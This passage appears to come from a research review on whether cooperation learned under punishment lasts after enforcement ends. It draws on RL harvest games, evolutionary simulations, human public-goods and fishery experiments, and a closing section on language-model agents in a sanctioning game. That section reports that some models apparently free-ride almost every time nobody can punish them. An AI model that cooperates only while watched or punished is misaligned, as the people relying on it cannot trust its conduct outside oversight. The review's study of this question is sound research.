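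At a discount factor of 0.99, this later harvest is worth about 0.84 apples now to an agent that gets all of it, and 0.12 to each of seven agents that share it equally. Eating the last apple now is worth 1, which is much more than waiting is worth to an agent with neighbors and slightly more than it is worth to a lone agent. Agapiou and colleagues remark that a lone agent has no reason to eat the last apple, which is true for total reward but not for discounted reward in a patch this small. With more bare trees around the last apple, the patch would recover faster and a lone agent would again do better to wait.

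The main measure would be

last apples taken / opportunities to take one.

An opportunity would arise when the agent sees the only apple left in a patch, can reach it within five steps and is closer to it than any neighbor. An agent that took the apple in 30 of 200 opportunities would have a rate of 15%. The number of opportunities matters too, because an agent that learned to avoid patches guarded by others might rarely get near a last apple, and its low total could look like restraint.

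The predictions below are relative to agents trained without a beam. In the last column, the remaining apple is golden, and the agent has seen in training that a golden apple is worth ten ordinary ones.

| What punishment taught | Beam disabled, no signal | Beam disabled, white neighbors | White neighbors, golden apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| To avoid fines | Takes few at first, perhaps more after one goes unpunished | Takes about as many | Takes about as many |
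| A habit of restraint | Takes few | Takes few | Takes few |
| A preference for leaving the apple | Takes few | Takes few | Takes many, if ten apples outweigh the preference |

Testing agents with the white neighbors separates fear of fines from habit and preference, and testing them with the golden apple helps separate habit from preference. If agents trained with the beam take as many last apples as agents trained without it, even while the beam works, then punishment has not taught them to spare apples and they have no learned restraint to transfer.

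The result could also fall in between. Let u be the rate among agents trained without a beam, b the rate among punished agents while the beam works, and c their rate among white neighbors. The share of restraint that transfers is then

(u − c) / (u − b).

If u is 60%, b is 10% and c is 35%, half of the restraint has transferred. The experimenter should report each agent's result separately, because the average could be the same whether every agent holds back about half as much as before or half the agents still hold back fully and the rest have stopped.

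## Simulated populations in which restraint becomes a disposition

Agents in the earlier games learned restraint, if at all, by trial and error. Punishment can also act over generations, by affecting which agents survive and reproduce. It could then change agents' dispositions, such as how much they eat by default or how they react to a loss, and these might outlast the enforcers that produced them. In the main simulation of this process, punishment did change dispositions, but the agents evolved mainly to respond to punishment. The model's equations imply that they would eat more once it stopped.

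### A mood that can evolve

People feel bad about breaking norms even when nobody will punish them. In *Normative Feeling*, Anagnou, Polani and Salge (2025) ask how such feelings could have evolved from purely material interests. Even some bacteria punish, releasing toxins against neighbors that don't contribute to a shared biofilm, so punishment may have influenced the evolution of something as old as mood.

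The simulation starts with 100 agents and 1,000 units of a shared resource, which grows by an average of 10 units per step. Agents gain energy by eating and use 0.1 units of it per step. They die if their energy falls below 0 and reproduce when it exceeds 10. Offspring inherit their parent's traits, and each trait has a 10% chance of changing randomly. Agents also have a 1% chance of dying at each step whatever their energy, which limits the average life to about 100 steps. A run lasts 2,000 steps.

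Each agent sees how much the previous ten agents ate and sanctions any that ate more than it tolerates. A sanction takes 0.6 units of energy from the target and 0.06 from the punisher. An agent that increases its bite from 0.3 to 0.8 units gains 0.5, so even one additional sanction leaves it worse off.

Mood is a single number, M, that changes with what happens to the agent and in turn changes how it behaves:

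- Change in mood: ΔM = S₁W₁ + S₂W₂ + …, where each S is a stimulus and each W is the weight the agent gives it
- Next mood: (M + α × ΔM) × β, where α is the agent's sensitivity to stimuli and β is the share of its mood that carries over to the next step
- Amount eaten: base bite + w × M
- Tolerance of others' eating: base tolerance + v × M

The stimuli include hunger, injury from sanctions, the sight of others being punished and the agent's average energy gain over the last ten steps. The weights W, w and v start at random values and can be positive or negative, so evolution determines whether a bad mood makes an agent eat more or less.

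Suppose an agent has a base bite of 0.2 and a neutral mood. Let α and β both be 0.5, let w and the weight on energy gain both be 1, and ignore the other stimuli. If the agent has been losing 0.2 units of energy per step, its mood falls to (0 − 0.1) × 0.5 = −0.05, and it eats 0.15 units. If it keeps losing energy at the same rate, its mood settles at −0.1 and it eats 0.1 units. Reversing the signs of both w and the weight on energy gain would produce the same eating, so which moods count as "good" is a convention. Anagnou and colleagues call a mood good if energy gains push the agent's mood in that direction.

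### What competition and punishment selected for

Without sanctions, agents evolved to eat more when hungry or losing energy. Their populations grew while the resource was plentiful, then exhausted it and collapsed. With sanctions, agents evolved to eat less when they were losing energy and when they saw others being punished. Eating less while losing energy makes sense if the loss is often a punishment for eating too much.

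The evidence for these responses comes from correlations between weights across 1,000 runs per condition. To check that mood caused the change in eating, Anagnou and colleagues raised every agent's mood by 200 units for 200 steps at a time. On average, agents in the punishment condition then ate more and punished more, although some populations punished less. This was a very large increase, since bites started between 0 and 1, so the test shows the direction of the response but not how strongly an ordinary change in mood would affect eating.

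Punishment also led different populations to eat different amounts. The table shows the variance in how much agents tried to eat at the end of the runs.

| | Competition | Punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Within a population, on average | 0.005 | 0.076 |
| Between the averages of different populations | 0.002 | 0.038 |

The variance within a population started at 0.29. Anagnou and colleagues count a process as normative if it meets two criteria: agents within a population converge on a behavior, and different populations can converge on different behaviors under the same conditions. Punishment meets both, whereas competition drives every population toward taking as much as possible.

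However, agents in the same population converge only loosely under punishment. Two of them typically differ in bite size by about 0.39, compared with 0.48 for two agents from different populations. Some of the variation between populations may also be due to chance, because averages drift more in small populations. Running the model with equally small populations and no sanctions would show how much.

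The populations were small because sanctions waste energy. Without sanctions, each agent would need 0.1 units per step, and the resource's growth could support at most 100 agents. If each agent received and imposed one sanction per step, it would need another 0.66 units, and the resource could support only 13 agents. With one sanction every ten steps, the resource could support about 60.

Anagnou and colleagues' plots of population size under punishment include only runs that evolved heavy punishment and conserved energy. These populations avoided the collapse seen under competition but stayed very small. The researchers attribute the small size to sanctions taking energy that agents would otherwise have used to reproduce. As in Perolat and colleagues' apple game, the resource may therefore have lasted partly because fewer agents were consuming it, not because each one took less.

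### What happens when sanctions stop

Anagnou and colleagues never withdrew punishment, but their equations imply what should happen if they did. Suppose the agent from the earlier example is now sanctioned about once every six steps, which takes an average of 0.1 units of energy per step. Each step, it eats 0.2 units, uses 0.1 and loses 0.1 to sanctions, so its energy is stable and its mood is neutral.

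If the sanctions stop, the agent starts to gain 0.1 units per step. Its mood improves, so it eats more, gains energy faster and improves its mood further. In general, the agent settles where

E = B + k × (E − 0.1 − L),

with E the amount eaten, B the base bite, L the average loss to sanctions, and k the total effect of energy gain on eating once mood has settled. Here k is 0.5, so the agent ends up eating 0.3 units instead of 0.2. Growth of 10 units per step could feed 50 agents at the old rate but only 33 at the new one. If β were 0.8 instead of 0.5, k would be 2 and eating would never settle. Each increase would improve the agent's mood enough to cause a larger one, until the resource ran out.

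This change would begin within a few steps of the last sanction, without any evolution. The agent's mood works like a running estimate of how much punishment it is receiving, so the agent holds back because punishment deters it, although this response is inherited. Over later generations, selection would probably also favor larger bites, as it did in the populations that never had sanctions.

Some restraint could still last, because punishment may also have selected for a smaller base bite, which an agent keeps for life. Anagnou and colleagues report bites only after mood has adjusted them, so their results don't show whether this happened. An experimenter could find out by stopping all sanctions and tracking the bites of agents that were already alive.

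Without punishment, agents that eat less when losing energy would not protect the resource in lean periods. Agents in this model get their full bite until the resource runs out, so they would start losing energy too late to save it.

### Could scolding replace punishment?

Anagnou and colleagues suggest that agents with similar moods could regulate each other with signals. An agent might yell at a greedy neighbor, which would lower the neighbor's mood and make it eat less, and neither agent would lose energy to a sanction. The researchers leave for future work the question of whether such signals would evolve.

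In the model, a scolding would be another stimulus with its own weight. An agent with a weight of zero would ignore it and keep eating. If no sanction followed, that agent would gain more energy than its neighbors and have more offspring. In a stable population of 50, at least one agent is born every two steps on average, so an agent with a changed response to scolding would appear at least every 20 steps. Anagnou and colleagues call agents that lose this response "emotional free-riders". They also point out that agents could use signals to make others eat less, leaving more for the signalers, and that this would favor agents that ignore signals.

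Occasional sanctions could keep agents responding to scoldings. An agent that cuts its bite from 0.3 to 0.2 gives up 0.1 units, while a sanction takes 0.6. Heeding a scolding therefore leaves the agent better off on average if more than one in six ignored scoldings leads to a sanction. Scoldings could make punishment much rarer, but agents would probably stop responding to them if punishment disappeared.

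### A minority that follows the majority

Restraint might last better if some agents followed their group's norms even when that reduced their own payoff. Odouard, Smirnova and Edelman (2021), in *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize*, tested whether such agents could survive and help in a population where about half of all actions go unobserved. Each agent can pay c to produce a larger benefit for its group. The group shares the benefits among its members but gives nothing to those it observes defecting. An agent knows its chance of being observed, which varies at random from 0 to 1, and cooperates when

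chance of being observed × expected share ≥ (1 − π) × c.

The variable π is the agent's propensity to cooperate. At π = 0, the condition is the usual one for deterrence, with the lost share as the sanction. If c is 1 and the share is 2, an agent with π = 0 cooperates only when its chance of being observed is at least 50%. At π = 0.5, the threshold falls to 25%, and at π = 1 the agent always cooperates.

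For agents that internalize norms, π moves toward 1 when most other agents cooperate and toward 0 otherwise. Other agents either keep a fixed π or change it in whichever direction gives them the highest payoff. Agents with higher payoffs leave more offspring, and more successful groups tend to displace less successful ones. The internalizers started at 2% of the population. The comparison runs had unconditional cooperators instead of internalizers.

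Internalizers were always a minority, and averaged only about 10% of the population in the conditions where they helped most. Yet when the benefit of cooperating was moderate relative to its cost, their presence usually at least doubled the amount of cooperation beyond the 5% that occurred by mistake. Most of the increase came from other agents. A few internalizers can make other agents less willing to defect, because more cooperators produce a larger share and an agent caught defecting then loses more. If the share rises from 1.25 to 2, an agent with π = 0 starts to cooperate once the chance of being observed reaches 50%, rather than 80%.

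Odouard and colleagues built two versions of the model. In one, highly cooperative groups stayed highly cooperative 96% of the time if more than a fifth of their members were internalizers, and 76% of the time otherwise. In the other, where groups occupied territory on a grid, internalizers helped cooperation recover from very low levels. With internalizers, a randomly chosen round of low cooperation had a 3% chance of falling within a low-cooperation period that lasted more than 3,000 rounds, compared with 33% without them.

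Internalizers can also adopt bad norms. When benefits were low, they made up as much as a third of the population but mostly internalized defection. When cooperation was common, they cooperated even when no one was watching, so agents that cooperated only when watched earned more and displaced them.

Odouard and colleagues did not remove punishment from their simulations, but their decision rule implies that with no chance of losing the share, every agent with π below 1 would defect, except by mistake. Internalizers are a minority, so even if all of them had reached π = 1, most of the group would be defecting and the internalizers' π would start to fall. This internalized restraint can keep an agent cooperating when unobserved, but only while enough others cooperate.

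### Agents built to stop calculating

Villatoro, Andrighetto and colleagues (2015), in *Self-Policing Through Norm Internalization*, designed agents that can internalize norms. Fifty agents share online services, and the quality of a service falls as more of them use it. Sharing a service keeps its provider busy for a while, so self-interested agents would rather use others' services without offering their own.

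Each agent keeps a score from 0 to 1 for a norm's salience, meaning how important the norm seems to be in the group. Compliance and punishment raise the score, and unpunished violations lower it. A fine with a message about the norm counts three times as much as a fine alone. At first, an agent complies only if it estimates that punishment is likely enough. Once salience reaches 1 and the agent has made the same decision ten times in a row, it complies automatically, without weighing the consequences.

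This restraint depends on what other agents do rather than on the expected sanction. If the enforcers left a group in which everyone complied, there would be no unpunished violations and the norm could last indefinitely. If violators then arrived and nobody punished them, the norm's salience could fall. An agent abandons an internalized norm when the norm's salience reaches 0 and a competing norm is more salient. Even justified exceptions weaken the norm, because observers count breaking it in an emergency as an unpunished violation.

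Villatoro and colleagues mixed these agents with ordinary learners that estimate each action's payoff from experience. More requests for services succeeded when there were more internalizing agents. This doesn't show how much internalization contributed, because the ordinary learners also never punished anyone. Punishing takes 1 unit from the punisher and 4 from the target, and the designers made internalizing agents ignore the punisher's loss. A better comparison would use agents that punish just as readily but keep calculating their payoffs.

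### When cooperation depends on the past

A group can also keep cooperating as enforcement becomes more burdensome, even if no agent has internalized a norm. *Emergence of cooperation under punishment* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated 10,000 learning agents on a grid, each playing a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbors. In each round, a cooperator had a 20% chance of punishing all its defecting neighbors. Without punishment, about 47% of agents cooperated.

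With the penalty fixed at 1, the researchers gradually raised the punisher's cost per punishment from 0 to 1, then lowered it again. Over a range of intermediate costs, cooperation was high if the cost had been rising and almost absent if it had been falling. This dependence on a system's past as well as on current conditions is called hysteresis.

This is because only cooperators punish. If the cost is 0.5, an agent gains a total of 0.4 across its four games by defecting, whatever its neighbors do. It also avoids the payoff it would lose by punishing other defectors.

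| Cooperating neighbors | Gain from defecting, including punishment costs avoided | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

In the short run, an agent does better by cooperating if at least three of its neighbors do, and by defecting otherwise. The trained agents, which also took later rewards into account, came to prefer cooperation at a slightly lower threshold. Clusters of cooperators can survive at a cost too high for cooperation to return once it has been lost.

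Punishment can also be worse than no punishment when penalties are too weak to deter defectors, because the cost of punishing them makes cooperation less attractive. When that cost was 0.4, cooperation fell almost to zero with a penalty of 0.62 but recovered to a high level with a penalty of 0.63.

Zhao and colleagues changed how much an agent had to give up to punish another, but they never removed punishment, and their agents kept learning throughout. If agents in an apple game had to give up more to use the punishment beam and the harvest stayed sustainable, the agents might still be deterring each other.

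### Writing the preference into the reward

Designers can avoid relying on punishment by including a social preference in the reward itself. McKee and colleagues did this in HarvestPatch, their version of the apple game. They represent the division of rewards as an angle,

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward),

and give each agent a target angle. The agent then learns to maximize

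own reward − w × |target angle − θ|,

where w sets the strength of the preference. A target of 0° favors rewards only for the agent itself, 45° favors equal rewards, and 90° favors rewards only for others. An agent that collects 4 apples while the others average 2 has an angle of 27°. If its target is 75°, it can move closer by leaving more apples for them.

In a population with targets averaging 75°, agents with higher targets spared more endangered apples. Each additional 10° raised the abstention score by about 0.065, on a scale where 1 means eating no endangered apples. These agents also kept farther from others, which made them less likely to exhaust a patch together.

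In principle, no enforcer is needed, because the agent loses pseudoreward for an unequal division whether or not anyone can punish it. McKee and colleagues did not test this directly, since the beam worked throughout.

The restraint would still have limits. When no rewards are negative, the angle can't differ from its target by more than 90°, so the penalty has a maximum and a valuable enough apple would outweigh it. The preference also concerns only how rewards are divided, so it would give an agent no reason to spare an apple that nobody else could ever benefit from.

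Choosing the right preference is also difficult. Populations in which every agent was an altruist, with a target of 90°, collected 1,553 apples' worth of reward on average, compared with 588 for selfish populations. But the altruists' equality score was only 0.29, compared with 0.90 for the selfish populations. Most of the altruists left the apples for others, while a few specialized in eating them, contrary to their built-in preference. Populations with a mixture of targets had a median reward of 27.8, compared with 15.8 for uniform ones.

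## Human groups after punishment is withdrawn

Economists have often had groups play a game with punishment, openly removed the punishment, and recorded what people did next. Most work on artificial agents lacks this test. In the best-known experiment, cooperation dropped at once and ended up no higher than in groups that had never had punishment. Other experiments have found lasting effects of past enforcement, mainly when participants had also heard a reason to cooperate or moved on to a different game.

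### Ten rounds with punishment, ten without

*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) uses a game in which cooperating means giving rather than taking less. Each of four players gets 20 tokens per round and can keep them or contribute them to a shared project. Each token contributed returns 0.4 tokens to every player, so the contributor loses 0.6 tokens and the other three gain 1.2 in total. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends the round with 32 tokens, but a player who keeps everything while the others contribute everything ends with 44.

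In rounds with punishment, players then see what each of the others gave and can assign punishment points. Each point takes away 10% of the target's earnings for that round. Assigning one point to a player costs the punisher 1 token, and assigning ten costs 30. Among full contributors, three points are enough to make free riding less profitable than contributing, because they cut the free rider's earnings from 44 tokens to 30.8. Three other players can impose that penalty for 1 token each. In fixed groups, players who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 points on average.

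The 112 participants each played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, some starting with punishment and others without. Nobody knew there would be a second phase until the first was over. The experimenters then announced the new rules, so participants who had started with punishment knew it was gone. In some sessions the same four people stayed together, and in others the experimenters reshuffled the groups every round.

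The table gives average contributions in tokens, calculated from the paper's results for each session and group.

| Groups | Order | With punishment | Without punishment | Last round without punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Punishment first | 16.1 | 7.4 | 3.6 |
| Fixed | Punishment second | 17.6 | 7.6 | 3.0 |
| Reshuffled | Punishment first | 11.9 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Reshuffled | Punishment second | 10.7 | 4.5 | 2.0 |

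People who had just played ten rounds with punishment gave about as much without it as people who had never experienced it. The formula for the proposed orchard test puts the share of cooperation that transferred at roughly zero in the fixed groups and slightly negative in the reshuffled ones. The samples are small (four fixed groups against six, and two reshuffled sessions against one), and ten-round averages could hide a brief carry-over at the start. But the results make a large or lasting effect unlikely.

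In the reshuffled sessions that began with punishment, contributions dropped significantly in the first round without it. They kept falling until round 18, then leveled off slightly below 2 tokens. The first drop must have been a response to the announcement, because participants had not yet seen anyone give less. Deterrence predicts this response, although some participants may have cut back only because they expected others to.

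The later decline may have a different cause. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) attributes the usual decline in such games to people who want to match most, but not all, of what others contribute. If everyone gave 80% of the previous round's average, contributions would fall from 12 tokens to 2 in eight rounds, without anyone setting out to free ride.

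Contributions rose just as abruptly when the rounds with punishment came second, before anyone had been punished. In fixed groups, 82.5% of people gave all 20 tokens in the last round with punishment, while 53% of the same people gave nothing in the last round without it.

### Talking and fining in a common-pool game

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, studied a game closer to a fishery. In each round, players divided their tokens between a common resource and a safe alternative that paid 5 cents per token. Putting more into the resource eventually lowered everyone's return. Some groups could talk, some could fine each other, and others could do both.

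Ostrom (1998), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, reports the results for games in which each player had 25 tokens per round.

| What players could do | Earnings as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | −3% |
| Fine each other | 39% |
| Talk before every round | 62% |
| Talk once, then fine each other | 85% |
| Agree on a strategy and set their own fines | 93% |

The figures for groups with experimenter-set fines leave out what players lost to fines and to the fees for imposing them. Subtracting these losses eliminates the gains from fines alone and reduces the 85% figure to 69%. Players mostly fined those who had taken the most, but some who had been fined took what Ostrom calls "blind revenge" on light users, whom they suspected of fining them.

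Talk worked partly because it let players sanction cheating verbally. Players learned only the group's total, so they couldn't tell who had broken an agreement, but they could complain about it at the next meeting. A remark such as "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" was often enough to make the offender comply again. When players had only 10 tokens each and less to gain by cheating, they broke their agreements on 19 of 368 occasions.

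These experiments added punishment to a game that had started without it, so they provide little evidence about withdrawal. The players who could set their own fines had taken part in earlier sessions with fines. Four of the six groups adopted an agreement with fines, and their members broke it 4% of the time. The other two groups earned 56% of the maximum and had a defection rate of 42%. Earlier experience with fines evidently didn't keep those players cooperating, although groups that fail to agree may also contain less cooperative people.

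Later experiments have produced mixed results on whether fines alone protect a common-pool resource. *The Perils of Peer Punishment* (de Melo and Piaggio, 2012) cites one study in which fines increased cooperation and another in which they made no significant difference. In a third, by Janssen and colleagues (2010), fines reduced harvesting only when combined with communication.

### A fine with a reason attached

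A zap in the apple game is a fine without an explanation, so the zapped agent has to work out what it did wrong. *Punish and Voice* (Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues, 2013) tested whether a fine has a more lasting effect when it comes with a stated norm. In each treatment, twelve fixed groups of four played a public goods game for thirty rounds, with contributions from 0 to 20. The first ten and last ten rounds had no fines or messages in any treatment.

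In rounds 11–20, some groups could impose fines that took 3 units from the target and 1 from the punisher. Others could send a free message with the amount one should contribute and one of three reasons: everyone would be better off, it was the right thing to do, or there would otherwise be consequences. The remaining groups could do both.

| Available in rounds 11–20 | Average contribution, rounds 1–10 | Rounds 16–20 | Rounds 21–30 |
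|---|---|---|---|
| Fines | 6.25 | 10.65 | 3.75 |
| Messages | 8.33 | 9.90 | 5.05 |
| Both | 8.23 | 14.46 | 9.08 |

After the experimenters withdrew fines and messages, groups that had used both still gave more than the others (p = 0.04 for the difference among the three treatments). They gave slightly more than in their own first ten rounds, while contributions in the other groups fell well below their starting levels. This drop doesn't prove that fines or messages alone did harm, because contributions in this game tend to decline anyway, and no group played all thirty rounds without either.

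Andrighetto and colleagues argue that people learn the norm from the message and learn from the fine that the group takes it seriously. In groups with fines alone, people had to find the expected contribution by trial and error, and they punished more than five times as often. In an earlier experiment by Noussair and Tucker, players could add a disapproval rating to a fine, which expressed displeasure but didn't specify how much to give. This also increased cooperation, but the losses from punishment still reduced the group's earnings.

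The groups with both tools may have kept contributing simply because players were matching each other's contributions. They could identify each other throughout and had just seen their three groupmates contribute generously, so those who like to match others would continue for a while without having internalized anything. Reshuffling the players at round 21, so that those with different histories met as strangers, would help separate the two explanations.

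The result also conflicts with the experiment by Janssen and colleagues, in which cooperation lasted longer after communication alone than after communication with punishment. Their participants could talk at length and decide whether to adopt fines and how large to make them. The order in which communication and fines became available also affected the results. The lasting effect of combining a fine with a message may therefore depend on details that neither experiment isolated.

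### Habits carried into another game

Restraint that disappears when a game's rules change could still influence behavior elsewhere. In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand had participants play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in an environment that rewarded either cooperation or defection. The participants then played one-shot, anonymous games, where generosity could not win a partner's later cooperation.

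The first stage had no fines. Players could punish a defecting partner by refusing to keep cooperating, which matters only if the game is likely to continue. Two cooperators earned 4 points each and two defectors earned 1 each. In the cooperative environment, defecting against a cooperator gained 1 extra point, and each round had a 7/8 chance of leading to another. If the partner then defected for the rest of the game, the first defector would lose 3 points per round for an average of seven more rounds. In the other environment, defecting gained 2 extra points and the chance of another round was only 1/8, so the first defector would lose an average of about 0.4 points in total from the same retaliation.

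In the first experiment, 96 people played just over 50 rounds each. Afterward, those from the cooperative environment were substantially more generous. The gap appeared even in the dictator game, in which one person decides how much money to give to someone who has no say. Wealth doesn't explain the gap, because the experimenters had adjusted the starting payments, and the more generous group finished the first stage with slightly less money.

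In a second experiment, with 122 people, participants from the cooperative environment were more willing to pay to punish someone who had been selfish toward a third person. There was also some evidence that participants from the other environment punished cooperators more often.

In both experiments, the first stage had much less influence on people who scored high on a test of reflective thinking. Peysakhovich and Rand conclude that people carry over an intuitive rule of thumb, which they can override when they stop to think. That sounds more like a habit than a considered preference. But the experimenters measured reflectiveness rather than assigning it, so a related trait could explain the difference.

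These findings seem to contradict the absence of carry-over in the public goods game with fines. The comparison groups may explain much of the difference. Fehr and Gächter compared people who had experienced punishment with people just starting the experiment, while Peysakhovich and Rand compared people who had learned to cooperate with people who had spent up to 45 short games learning to defect. The gap in the second study could reflect more generosity in the first group, less in the other, or both. A third group that went straight to the one-shot games would help to show which. One-shot games also give participants no chance to see others free ride and adjust, so an effect that would fade within a few rounds can still appear.

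Fines can produce a similar carry-over. In *From good institutions to good norms*, Stagnaro, Arechar and Rand (2017) had participants play a repeated public goods game either with a central institution that punished people or without punishment. Those who played under the institution gave more in a later dictator game. They were not significantly more willing to punish selfishness themselves, except indirectly, because more generous people punished more. A group used to central enforcement might therefore stay generous for a while after the institution disappears, but not take over the punishing. The comparison group had again played a game in which cooperation usually declines, so the result may partly reflect discouragement in that group.

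### Beliefs, preferences and how long the effect lasts

People may keep cooperating because they expect others to, or because they have come to value cooperation itself. These motives are hard to separate in a public goods game, because people who like to match others give more when they expect others to give more. The dictator game mostly avoids this problem because the recipient does nothing. Peysakhovich and Rand also ran an online version in which the recipients were strangers who hadn't taken part in the first stage. The difference in giving remained, so participants weren't simply repaying people who had treated them well. This is evidence for a change in preferences or habits rather than a change in beliefs.

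In Engl, Riedl and Weber (2021), groups played two identical public goods games, only one of which had an institution that enforced contributions. The institution raised contributions in the other game too, along with participants' own willingness to cooperate and their expectations of others, even toward strangers. This shows that restraint can spread to a setting without enforcement, but because the first game was still enforced, it doesn't show that restraint lasts after enforcement ends.

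Beliefs probably matter more in repeated games than in one-shot games, because a participant who expects others to keep giving after punishment ends will soon see whether they do. If even a few people were only avoiding fines, the rest see contributions fall and cut their own. Cooperation could therefore collapse once the enforcers leave, even in a group where many people have a real preference for cooperating. Agents that infer rules from their neighbors' compliance are vulnerable to the same collapse.

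None of these experiments shows that the effect lasts long. The one-shot games came straight after the first stage, in the same session. The groups that had combined fines with messages kept an advantage over ten rounds, but their contributions were already declining. Inviting the same people back a week later would be an easy way to test whether any of the effect remains.

### When punishment makes things worse

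Withdrawing punishment can also leave people less cooperative than they were before it began. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten Israeli day-care centers where parents sometimes collected their children late. Six introduced a small fine for late pickup. Lateness at those centers roughly doubled and stayed high after they abolished the fine.

The fine may have led parents, who had previously felt guilty about imposing on the staff, to treat lateness as a service they could buy. It may also have taught them that nothing worse would happen if they were late, and they would still remember that after it was abolished. On either account, a weak fine can displace a stronger motive, whereas the deterrence formula treats p × s as an addition to whatever already restrains people. Trained agents in the apple game have no guilt to displace, but they could still learn from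 a mild penalty that nothing worse is coming.

Punishment also does damage when the wrong people are punished. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran a public goods game with punishment in cities around the world and found that in some places people often punished others who had contributed more than they had themselves. Such antisocial punishment makes generosity less attractive and raises q, the chance that a cooperator gets punished.

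de Melo and Piaggio found the same problem among people who harvest a real common-pool resource. They brought together 44 fishers from five communities around two coastal lagoons in Uruguay. In each round, groups of four chose how many nets to use, from one to eight. An additional net earned its owner 6 points and reduced the other three players' earnings by 36 points in total. If everyone used eight nets, each earned 144 points, compared with 354 if everyone used one.

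In half the rounds, fishers could pay to express disapproval of others' choices. The target lost no money but had to hold up a yellow, orange or red flag during the next round. This option reduced fishing by about 0.2 nets per person overall. In groups that mixed two communities, the reduction was about 0.4 nets, whether or not a person had received a flag. In groups from a single community, the flags had no significant effect.

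Fishers who cooperated directed their disapproval at free riders, but free riders also directed a good deal at cooperators, who responded by fishing more. de Melo and Piaggio conclude that groups need to coordinate their punishment so that it sends a clear signal. The flags were available in rounds 6–10 and withdrawn in rounds 11–15. Allowing for the flags and the make-up of the groups, fishing was about 0.4 nets higher in the second half of the experiment than in the first. That gives no sign of lasting restraint, though the experimenters also regrouped the players at the same point.

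A bad experience with punishment can also affect the rules that people later make for themselves. In *Learning from regulatory failure*, DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues had 288 students manage a simulated common-pool resource for real money. Some groups began with fines but no way to talk, which was meant to simulate abusive enforcement. Those that later designed their own systems without guidance held on to early misconceptions, either abandoned enforcement or created cruder versions of it, and cooperated less. Groups prompted to discuss whether and why to use fines learned from the same experience, and their enforcement improved cooperation.

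### What people bring with them

Participants in these experiments have been learning norms all their lives. Fehr and Gächter report that in earlier public goods games without punishment, people gave 40–60% of their tokens in the first rounds, before they had learned anything about their group. By the final round, 73% of 1,042 people gave nothing. As in the apple game, an untrained agent also harvests moderately at first, but only because it moves at random. When punishment ends, people can rely on norms they learned before the experiment, whereas an agent trained from scratch has only what it learned in the game.

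Dutta, Levine and Modica (2017), in *The Whip and the Bible*, build this difference into a model. A share φ of the population has internalized the group's norm and suffers a loss of γ for breaking it. Everyone else responds only to punishment. Only internalizers are willing to report violations, and a person who complies still looks guilty with probability π. If the penalty is P, the most that a selfish person can be induced to contribute is

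φ × (1 − π) × P.

This is the earlier deterrence condition, where φ is the chance that a violation leads to punishment and φπ is the chance that compliance does. Internalizers will contribute up to γ more.

Suppose half the population are internalizers, π is 0.1, P is 20 tokens and γ is 4. Selfish people then contribute up to 9 tokens and internalizers up to 13, for an average of 11. Without punishment, selfish people give nothing and internalizers give 4, for an average of 2. These values were chosen to resemble the reshuffled groups in the public goods game, so the match is not evidence for the model. The example does show that contributions can change this much without anyone's preferences changing.

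The model assumes that φ depends on the problems a society faces outside the laboratory, so a few rounds of punishment can't change it. That would explain why playing with punishment first or second made no difference. The dictator games suggest that this assumption is too strict and that people's willingness to give can shift a little within an hour.

Among the Uruguayan fishers, people from one community used between 1.3 and 2.5 fewer nets per round than people from the other four, after adjusting for age and wealth. These gaps are several times larger than the effect of the flags. They may reflect local norms that the fishers brought to the experiment, although other differences between the communities could also explain them.

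An experimenter can tell people that punishment is over, and they can change their behavior in the next round, but a grid-world agent gets no such announcement. Language models placed in the same games are closer to people in this respect, since they can read the rules and have learned about human norms from text. Grid-world agents also train for millions of steps, while people play ten rounds, so punishment has far more time to create a habit in the agents. The rapid collapse in human groups is therefore weak evidence that an agent's restraint would collapse as fast.

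Very different learners can also produce similar group results. Ostrom describes simulations by Peter Deadman (1997), who programmed artificial agents with rules of thumb like those that players of the common-pool game reported using. In games without talk or fines, the agents' harvests rose and fell much as the human groups' had, and their average earnings were similar. But the agents had no norms to carry over, so this resemblance doesn't predict what they would do after a period of punishment.

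## Language models choosing between groups with and without punishment

In most of the human experiments, the experimenter decided when punishment was available. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), language-model agents instead chose each round between a group whose members could punish each other and one whose members could not. Some models seem to have free-ridden almost every time nobody could punish them, while others kept contributing. The models' weights stayed fixed, so the results show how a finished model responds to the rules and history in its prompt, but not what it would learn from training under punishment.

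### One round of the game

Seven copies of the same model play 15 rounds. Each round, every agent picks a group and decides how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to that group's pool. The pool grows by a factor of 1.6 and goes in equal shares to the group's n members, so an agent that contributes c tokens earns

20 − c + 1.6 × (total contributions in its group) / n.

Every agent then has another 20 tokens. Agents in the sanction-free group simply keep them. In the sanctioning group, an agent can spend 1 token either to give another member 1 token or to take 3 away. This stage adds

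20 − tokens spent + rewards received − 3 × punishments received.

In the paper's example, the sanctioning group has only two members. One contributes 15 tokens and the other 5. The pool of 20 becomes 32, so each gets 16. The generous agent then has 21 tokens and its partner has 31. The generous agent next spends 1 token and receives 1 reward from its partner, so it finishes with 21 + 20 − 1 + 1 = 41. If it spent that token on punishing its partner, the partner, which spent 1 token on the reward, finishes with 31 + 20 − 1 − 3 = 47.

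The partner is still ahead, but it would have done better to contribute 15 as well and avoid the punishment. In a pair, an agent that withholds a token saves 1 and loses 0.8 from the pool, so the partner gained 2 by withholding 10 tokens and lost 3 to the punishment. In a group of seven, withholding all 20 tokens gains about 15.4, so it takes six punishments, one from each other member, to make free riding unprofitable. An agent alone in a group gets back 1.6 tokens for each one it contributes, so it faces no dilemma.

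In a group of seven, agents earn 52 tokens each per round if all contribute fully and 40 each if all free ride. The prompts describe the rules and up to five past rounds but don't suggest a goal. The experimenters reshuffle the agents' labels every round, so no agent can track another across rounds.

### Contributions, groups and punishments

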